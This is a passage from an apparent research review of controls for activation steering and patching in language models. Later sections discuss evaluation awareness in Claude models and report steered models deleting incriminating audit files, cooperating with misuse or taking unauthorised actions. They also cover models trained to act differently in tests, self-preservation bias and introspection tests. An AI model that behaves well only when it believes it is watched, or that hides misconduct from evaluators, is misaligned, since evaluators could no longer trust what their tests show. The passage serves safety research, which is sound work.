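| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended both when Raj added its vectors and when Raj subtracted them. The hallucination vectors made hallucination slightly more common in free text in both cases.

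### Random directions of equal size

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change what a model writes, so researchers need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Raj made this comparison and added two other controls: vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while the average for each type of control was close to zero.

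This is good evidence that the direction matters. However, random vectors can push the behaviour either way, so their average effect can be near zero even if individual vectors have large effects. Raj also compared each steering vector with the spread of its random counterparts, but 20 random vectors per comparison give only a rough estimate of that spread.

The choice of layer needs a control too. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how models infer what a drug does from the ending of its name. A direction trained at layer 8 reversed 84 per cent of answers in one test and 76 per cent in another. A random direction and a direction trained at layer 23, where earlier interventions had done little, both had almost no effect.

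A random vector is a weak control because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, it barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. Vectors built from other tasks are a stricter control. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task they were studying, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same size.

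Controls can also be easy to misread. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane defined by the refusal direction and a second direction. Replacing the second direction with a random one made steering worse in most models, but steering still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The plane still contained the refusal direction, so this result doesn't show that a random direction alone can steer the model.

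Another useful comparison is how large a push must be before it has any effect. In preliminary tests on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, researchers rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Difference-of-means directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin, had an effect at much smaller angles than sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like random directions. This is evidence against treating those features as the units in which the model computes. But a contrast between two languages probably combines many properties, so it may be unfair to expect a single feature to have as strong an effect.

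### Prompts and sparse features

The obvious baseline for controlling a model is to prompt it for what we want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. However, methods such as difference of means were best at detecting whether a text contains a concept. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention simple topics such as coffee or chess. Intervening on the activations often made the text less coherent, and prompting gave better results.

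The ranking of sparse autoencoders is still in dispute. A 2026 reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

These comparisons are better evidence about how well each method controls the model than about how the model works. A prompt can change a behaviour without revealing how the model produces it. A vector that steers less well than a prompt may also still be part of the mechanism the model normally uses. A prompt can affect every layer and every later word, while a researcher usually adds a vector at one layer, where it may carry only part of the information the model uses.

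### Many vectors with the same effect

Another problem is that different vectors may have the same effect on the output. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that "orthogonal perturbations achieve 95–100% of the original steering efficacy". This could easily be taken to mean that a vector at right angles to v works almost as well as v. The full paper shows that the experiment was different. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, kept v and added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They then compared

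v with v + v⊥

The original vector was present in full both times. The result shows that the addition had little effect on the measured trait, which could be true even if v were the only direction that worked.

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. For a small push of strength α along a steering vector v, the logits change by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' rates of change with respect to the activations. Adding a vector from the null space of J to v leaves this change the same, so we can't tell from the output which of the two vectors the model "really" uses. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the vectors differ only by a part that doesn't affect the output. They could still share a part that belongs to the model's natural mechanism.

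The random additions changed the model's output, but apparently in ways that had little to do with the trait. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made v⊥ as long as v and measured how far adding it moved the next-word logits. In Qwen, the shift was 85 to 105 per cent as large as the shift from steering, and in Llama it was 54 to 84 per cent as large.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding v⊥ changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This is expected from simple geometry. Suppose v moves the logits by a distance a, a random vector moves them by b, and the two movements are roughly at right angles. Replacing v then changes the logits by about √(a² + b²), which is more than b. For formality in Llama, a is 119 and b is 64, which gives a predicted change of 135, and the measured change was 137. Adding v⊥ would therefore change the logits less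 than replacing v even if v⊥ had no special relation to v.

They also compared difference-of-means vectors with the main direction of variation in the activations. Some pairs pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts got similar scores. This result is closer to what the abstract suggests. But the test compared the two sets of steered texts with each other, not with unsteered text, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also get similar scores.

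### Following the letter instead of the meaning

A vector can beat random controls and still represent a different property from the one its name suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector towards "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it captured the meaning, but should still favour C if it captured the letter.

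The table gives the average change in the model's preference, minus the effect of random vectors of equal size. The first row is the original arrangement, in which the letter and the meaning agree.

| A / B / C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
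| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors mostly tracked the option labels. When the labels became X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, a vector towards C made the model favour the third label, Z or 3, even if that option appeared in a different row.

The result did not hold on another dataset about social norms, where the vectors followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. Researchers therefore have to repeat the check for each vector, but it takes little work. It may also help explain why some of Raj's vectors worked on multiple-choice questions but not in free text.

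### The same answer from a different computation

Even a vector that follows the meaning may not recreate the internal state the model would naturally have. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text.

If a counter reads 5 and someone changes it to 8, adding 2 should then give 10, and doubling should give 16. An edit that only pushed the model towards the answer "10" would fail when the next instruction changed. In an experiment by Shih and colleagues, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces succeeded about 2 per cent of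 the time. This is strong evidence that later layers use the edited value as the current state.

They then tried function vectors on the same task. A function vector is an average of the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. For the first set of rules, it produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases. Despite this success rate, the function vector differed considerably from the successful edit. Their median cosine was only 0.25, and no more than about 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state.

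Shih and colleagues next compared steering with natural activations on ordinary language tasks. Qwen turned verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English words into Spanish. Each model was given one prompt with correct examples and another with the same examples but shuffled answers. The function vectors that restored the right behaviour on the shuffled prompts were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54 per cent of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and all later ones in Qwen, and 82 per cent in Llama.

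Copying the natural activation at the steering layer alone produced less than 2 per cent of that effect, and function vectors scaled down to the natural size had about as little effect. Successful steering therefore did not recreate the model's natural state at that layer, and such large vectors may well create off-distribution states. However, the interventions were fairly early, at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. The model may not yet have moved information about the task from the examples to the last word by then, and the vector might still lead to a natural state in later layers. The two cases were also chosen for their strong steering effects, so they don't show how common this is.

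### Three refusal vectors and one route

Tracing a vector's effect through the later layers gives more information than measuring its success rate alone. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of steering refusal in three small chat models. They used the steered and unsteered runs as the two sides of a patching experiment to estimate how much each connection between components contributed. About 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect.

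In two of the models, a difference-of-means vector and two trained vectors at the same layer pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. But their circuits shared about 90 per cent of their connections, and the circuit found for one vector also carried the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of that effect. Vectors that point in different directions can therefore work through the same part of the network, so their low cosines are less worrying.

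The experiments also showed that steering depended more on what attention heads copy from words than on which words they read. A head's attention scores determine which words it reads, and its value side determines what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues steered the models while holding one of these at its unsteered values. Fixing the scores reduced the effect of steering by 8.83 per cent on average, compared with 64 per cent for the value side. When they steered Gemma 2 2B to comply with harmful requests, it complied in 80 per cent of cases. This fell to 74 per cent with the scores fixed and 6 per cent with the value side fixed.

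Tanyel and Ayvaz, by contrast, found that holding attention fixed removed more than half of the extra effect of DAS directions. The results may differ because Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the activation of a single word, so the edit could spread only if later words attended to that word. Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every word, so the heads could pick it up from whichever words they already attended to.

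These results are better evidence of how steering affects the output than of how an unsteered model refuses. All three vectors were applied at the same layer and had the same target, and Cheng and colleagues studied no other behaviour, so part of the shared circuit could be a general route from that layer to the next word. Researchers could test this with a vector for a different behaviour. They could also disable the circuit in an unsteered model and see whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

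### Equal changes at neighbouring words

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used unusually good controls to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or has already evaluated the answer and retrieves the result. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

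At the line break straight after the answer, the model has not yet processed the request for a confidence rating. Steering there with the difference between high- and low-confidence cases still changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

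The most informative comparison came from a patching experiment. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with average activations, which lowered the model's confidence to the bottom level, and then restored the original activation at one position at a time. The table shows the results at layer 25.

| Position | Cosine between original and corrupted activation | Confidence recovered |
|---|---|---|
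| Line break after the answer | 0.999 | 24.3% |
| Next token | 0.999 | −1.4% |

The corruption had rotated both activations by about the same amount, so the size of the change can't explain why only one restoration worked. A probe could also read the model's confidence from the activation at the next token, even though restoring the activation there had no effect.

They then swapped activations at the line break between questions. An activation from a low-confidence case lowered the rating in a high-confidence case, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence controlled for the disruption of inserting an activation from another case. The effect therefore depended on the confidence of the case that supplied the activation.

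Blocking attention tested the model without adding anything to its activations. With a shorter prompt, preventing the final colon from reading the line break changed about 21 per cent of the ratings. Blocking the neighbouring token changed about 10 per cent, and preventing the colon from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than that. This supports the view that the model normally retrieves an evaluation it has already made.

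One safeguard they cite is that all the interventions stayed within the natural range of activations, but steering at strength 5 did not. Its cosines at the line break were 0.992 and 0.994, below the natural range of 0.998 to 1.000. Steering at strength 2 stayed within the range. The main conclusion still holds at strength 5, because steering moved the neighbouring token's activation about as far without changing the rating.

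### Where patching works and where steering works

The layers that patching identifies as important to a model's computation may not be good places to steer it. Early evidence for this came from Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that patching results were a poor guide to where editing a fact in a language model would succeed.

Probes can also be a poor guide to where steering will work. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examines how AI agents decide whether to ask the user a question or act without asking. In five model families, a probe could predict the decision at a much earlier layer than the one where steering along the probe's direction began to change it. The layer where steering began to work was at a different depth in different families.

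In some newer tests, patching has been a better guide to where steering works. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the layers where patching best restored a task overlapped substantially with the best layers for steering. The match was less consistent between models. Patching restored less in one Gemma model than in the Llama models, even though steering worked better in the Gemma model.

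Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tested whether patching can identify which attention heads to steer. In one task, they ran a prompt that asked for prose, but replaced one head's output with its output from a matching prompt that asked for verse. They scored the head by how much this raised the probability of a complete verse response relative to a prose one, then steered the highest-scoring heads. The other tasks were to make the model refuse requests and to make it less sycophantic.

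| How they chose the heads | Average steering success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| A faster approximation of patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head to zero | 0.26 |

These averages cover three models, three steering methods and many combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including poor ones. For difference-of-means vectors alone, the averages were 0.51 with patching, 0.37 with probes and 0.32 with random heads.

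Patching does help to find heads that can be steered, but this is a fairly easy test for it, because giving a head its output from a verse prompt is very similar to adding the average difference between verse and prose. Setting heads to zero tests which heads a behaviour depends on, and it identified steerable heads no better than chance. A head that a behaviour depends on may therefore be a poor place to induce that behaviour, although self-repair could also have hidden the importance of some heads.

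For some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering the chosen ones. In the sycophancy task, steering a random 3 per cent of heads could be enough for complete success on the original prompts. When so many sets of heads work, success with one of them is weak evidence of which heads the model normally uses.

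## Steering as evidence about test awareness and self-reports

Some judgements about a model's safety depend on what a steering vector represents. Developers test new models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better there than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Researchers have therefore suppressed directions associated with "this is a test" and checked whether behaviour gets worse. In separate work, they add a known direction to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

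### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's testing, describes an experiment with 100 artificial scenarios. Each gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting audit files that incriminated it. More than 80 per cent of the time, the model said it might be in a test. It did not misbehave in any of the scenarios.

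The researchers then subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content that had become more active on these scenarios during training. Four were differences between paired prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. Subtracting any of them made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misconduct was 0 to 5 per cent for most vectors, and the highest was 8 to 9 per cent.

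As a control, they subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. Mentions of testing fell less, and there was no misconduct in roughly 1,000 runs. The size of the disturbance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the eight or nine cases in 100. But the researchers gave only the features a standard length, so the control doesn't match the four paired-prompt vectors. Most random features also have nothing to do with the scenarios, so the control doesn't rule out that suppressing another relevant concept, such as caution, might increase misconduct just as much.

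| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the artificial scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explains some, but not all, of the newer model's good behaviour.

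Steering might have changed the model's behaviour through something other than test awareness. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. With one vector suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussing the decision. Unsteered models usually reason aloud before misbehaving in such scenarios, so the researchers considered that steering might have made the model take every available action or impaired its reasoning. They also considered that a vector might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour. They thought this less likely because their paired prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, though the model could still have learned to associate tests with good conduct.

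To check whether the features matter without steering, the researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activations predicted misconduct weakly but better than chance, even when measured only on the prompt. This is some evidence that the features affect behavior without steering, but a common cause could also explain the correlation. For example, a crudely written scenario might both look fake and make the right choice more obvious.

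### Controls in later Claude models

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 in automated audits, in which another model acts out scenarios with the model under test. Suppressing test-related vectors modestly increased misconduct. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so Anthropic attributed part of the increase to steering itself, which pushes the model into off-distribution states.

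In tests of deception and sycophancy, the unsteered model rarely mentioned being tested, yet suppressing several of the vectors made its behaviour worse. Other test-related vectors improved it, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. General disruption from steering would also explain this pattern more easily than a loss of test awareness, unless the model recognised the tests without saying so.

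For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a stricter control. It built control vectors the same way as the test-related vectors, but from neutral pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Of the four test-related vectors, only the one contrasting testing with conversation clearly increased misconduct in the audits. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects.

The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful requests, which suggests another explanation. Subtracting this vector also pushes the model towards "having a conversation with a user", which might make it more compliant regardless of any effect on test awareness. Anthropic suggests another reason the result may overstate the risk in real use. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it might do this with real users too.

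A lack of change is also hard to interpret, because steering may not have removed the awareness. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, misconduct stayed near zero with steering, and explicit mentions of testing nearly disappeared. The researchers then used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 tokens from each response. Signs of unspoken test awareness had become less common but were still frequent, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real.

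The oracle may also overestimate how many responses are test-aware, because a response counted as test-aware if the description of any one of its 50 tokens suggested a test. If each description independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a test, about 92 per cent of responses would count as test-aware even if none were.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing each of three vectors, all based on many automatically generated prompt pairs, moderately increased misconduct, again mostly cooperation with misuse. The neutral controls had smaller effects. Agreement between three vectors is better evidence than a result from one. However, one of the vectors is based on the contrast between agents that change their behavior when observed and agents that don't, so it includes information about conduct. This makes it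 harder to rule out that the vector changes conduct directly.

According to All Things How, suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it did in earlier models, and Anthropic said the finding needed further work. How much of the increase can be attributed to test awareness depends on how control vectors affected deception in the same tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extends the method to grader awareness, a model's internal recognition that something will score its work. Steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced test awareness significantly more than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

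Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on translating activations into words, rather than changing them, to analyse the model's internals. The researchers mostly examined responses from an early version that their monitoring had already flagged. In some, the translations described the scenario as a fake test, yet the model still took an unauthorised action. If the translations are right, recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But they are evidence that this recognition can be decoded from the activations, not that it affects what the model does.

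### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it believed all these scenarios were real, so we have no right answer to compare the steered behaviour with. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, solved this by training a model to behave differently in tests. It learned to add type hints, labels for the kind of data a variable holds, to Python code in tests but not in deployment. As intended, steering made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was in a test.

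The steering vector came from the model before this training, so it could not simply encode the new habit. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, which rules out the vector having worked by combining testing with good conduct. A model impaired by steering might also leave out type hints, so it matters whether the steered model still writes good code.

Success on such a model doesn't guarantee success on others. Anthropic used prompts from Hua and colleagues to build two of its four test-related vectors for Opus 4.6, but the vector that clearly increased misconduct was one of the other two. A habit researchers trained into a model may depend on a simpler representation than test awareness that developed during ordinary training does.

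*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose output contains a known marker of test awareness. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model could still be under evaluation. The best steering vector was less effective than the prompts. So when a vector leaves a model's behavior unchanged, it may have suppressed too little of the model's test awareness.

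*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the method of Hua and colleagues to check whether test awareness was hiding a bias towards self-preservation. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the bias score nearly unchanged. Steering towards awareness lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent and raised the share of responses that mentioned testing from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent. The first result is weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding a bias, because it rarely mentioned testing even without steering. The second suggests that awareness can lower the score, but confirming this would require showing that a control vector of equal size doesn't change it.

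Here too, vectors for a rival concept are a stricter control than random ones. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with sparse autoencoder features for scheming, and the model showed more test awareness. Features for sycophancy increased it by about the same amount. Someone who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that test awareness was specifically linked to scheming.

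### Asking a model about an injected concept

When researchers put an internal state into a model themselves, they know from the start what an accurate self-report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this approach, called concept injection, to test whether Claude models can report on their own activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey computed a vector by recording the activations on "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The vector was added to the activations while the model processed the question and wrote its answer.

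A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model first writes about bread and then infers from its own text that someone injected "bread". The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | 0 of 100 reported a thought |
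| Concept vector, best layer and strength | About 20% successful |
| The same, with an invitation to discuss any concept if there was no injection | 18% of 50 successful |
| Random vectors, four times as long | 9 of 100 reported a thought |

Lindsey included the third condition because a vector for "bread" might make the model claim a detection as a way to bring up bread. The invitation gave the model another way to bring it up, and the success rate hardly changed. The count of false alarms was also strict, because it included any false claim of detection, even if the model named no concept. But the 20 per cent success rate comes from the best layer and strength, so it may be somewhat optimistic. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

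Lindsey calls a report introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and doesn't come from the model reading its own output. The model must also internally represent the state as its own before reporting it. The experiment provides good evidence for the first three conditions in the successful trials, but only indirect evidence for the fourth.

### Detection or a push towards "yes"

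Two ordinary effects of steering could together look like introspection. The vector might make the model more likely to answer "yes". The model would then have to name something, and the vector would influence that choice too. To test for the first effect, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

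This control can miss a bias if the model is more certain about the unrelated questions. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 1 per cent for the question about injected thoughts and 0.01 per cent for a factual question. If a push changed both logit differences equally and raised the first probability to 20 per cent, it would raise the second to only about 0.25 per cent. A hundred trials would probably not reveal such a small increase.

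Later experiments suggest that the choice of control questions matters. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's control on Qwen and Llama models and also found no general bias towards "yes". But injection greatly increased "yes" answers to absurd questions that resembled the original question more closely.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) measured the change in the probability of "yes" directly. Injection raised it by up to 39.1 percentage points for questions about injected thoughts, and by less than 0.2 points for factual questions with obvious answers. For factual questions that the model often gets wrong, the increase reached 25.8 points, and in several conditions it was larger than for questions about injected thoughts. Random noise of equal size had almost no effect, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the increases. But some of the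 apparent detection may occur because injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions it is uncertain about.

A weaker question gave a similar result in Lindsey's own experiments. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept.

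Even a model that accurately detects injections may not be introspecting in Lindsey's sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own state or merely respond to something irregular. A model can notice a misspelled word in a prompt without representing anything about itself, and it might respond to unusual activations in the same way. Lindsey's results with random vectors fit this explanation, because those vectors correspond to no known concept. It is harder to explain how models name the injected concepts by irregularity alone, but ordinary steering could account for the naming.

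Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-32B model to detect steering, and that it detected 95.5 per cent of cases with no false alarms. This shows that a model can learn the task, but fine-tuning may have created a mechanism for this task alone. Lindsey found that models with only pretraining had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates, so Claude's ability may also depend on later training.

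Lindsey also tried an experiment that didn't ask Claude about injections. When Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it didn't belong, Claude later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude consulted its earlier activations. However, the injection may have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, in which case Claude could have accepted the word without checking what it had intended.

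### The most informative controls

Concept injection has an advantage over suppressing test awareness, because the experimenter knows whether a concept was injected and can count false alarms. But it tests reports about an artificial state, and a model could detect injected vectors and still be wrong about why it refused a request. Suppressing test awareness lets the experimenter study behaviour that matters directly for safety, but without knowing what the steered behaviour should be.

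For test awareness, the most informative control would be to suppress the same vector in scenarios the model already takes to be real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be tests and 5 per cent of those it takes to be real. The two explanations then predict different results, shown here with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Unsteered | Steering removes only test awareness | Steering weakens caution generally |
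|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes it to be a test | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Model takes it to be real | 5% | 5% | 9% |

If misconduct rose in the second row, the increase in the first would no longer be good evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. It is hard to know which scenarios belong in that row for Claude, because it may recognise a test without saying so. A model like the one Hua and colleagues trained would make this easier. Researchers could also train a second model to misbehave equally often in tests and in deployment, then apply the same steering. Any increase in its misconduct would be a false alarm, and would show how far to trust the method on models whose true behaviour is unknown.

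To test self-reports, researchers could inject a concept during one of two sentences and ask the model which one. A bias towards answering "yes" would not help it choose, so success would greatly strengthen the case for detection, although sensitivity to irregular activations could still explain it. To make that explanation less likely, they could replace the activations in one sentence with natural ones from another prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their study of confidence ratings. If the model's reports followed these natural states, researchers would have more reason to trust its self-reports when nothing has been injected.
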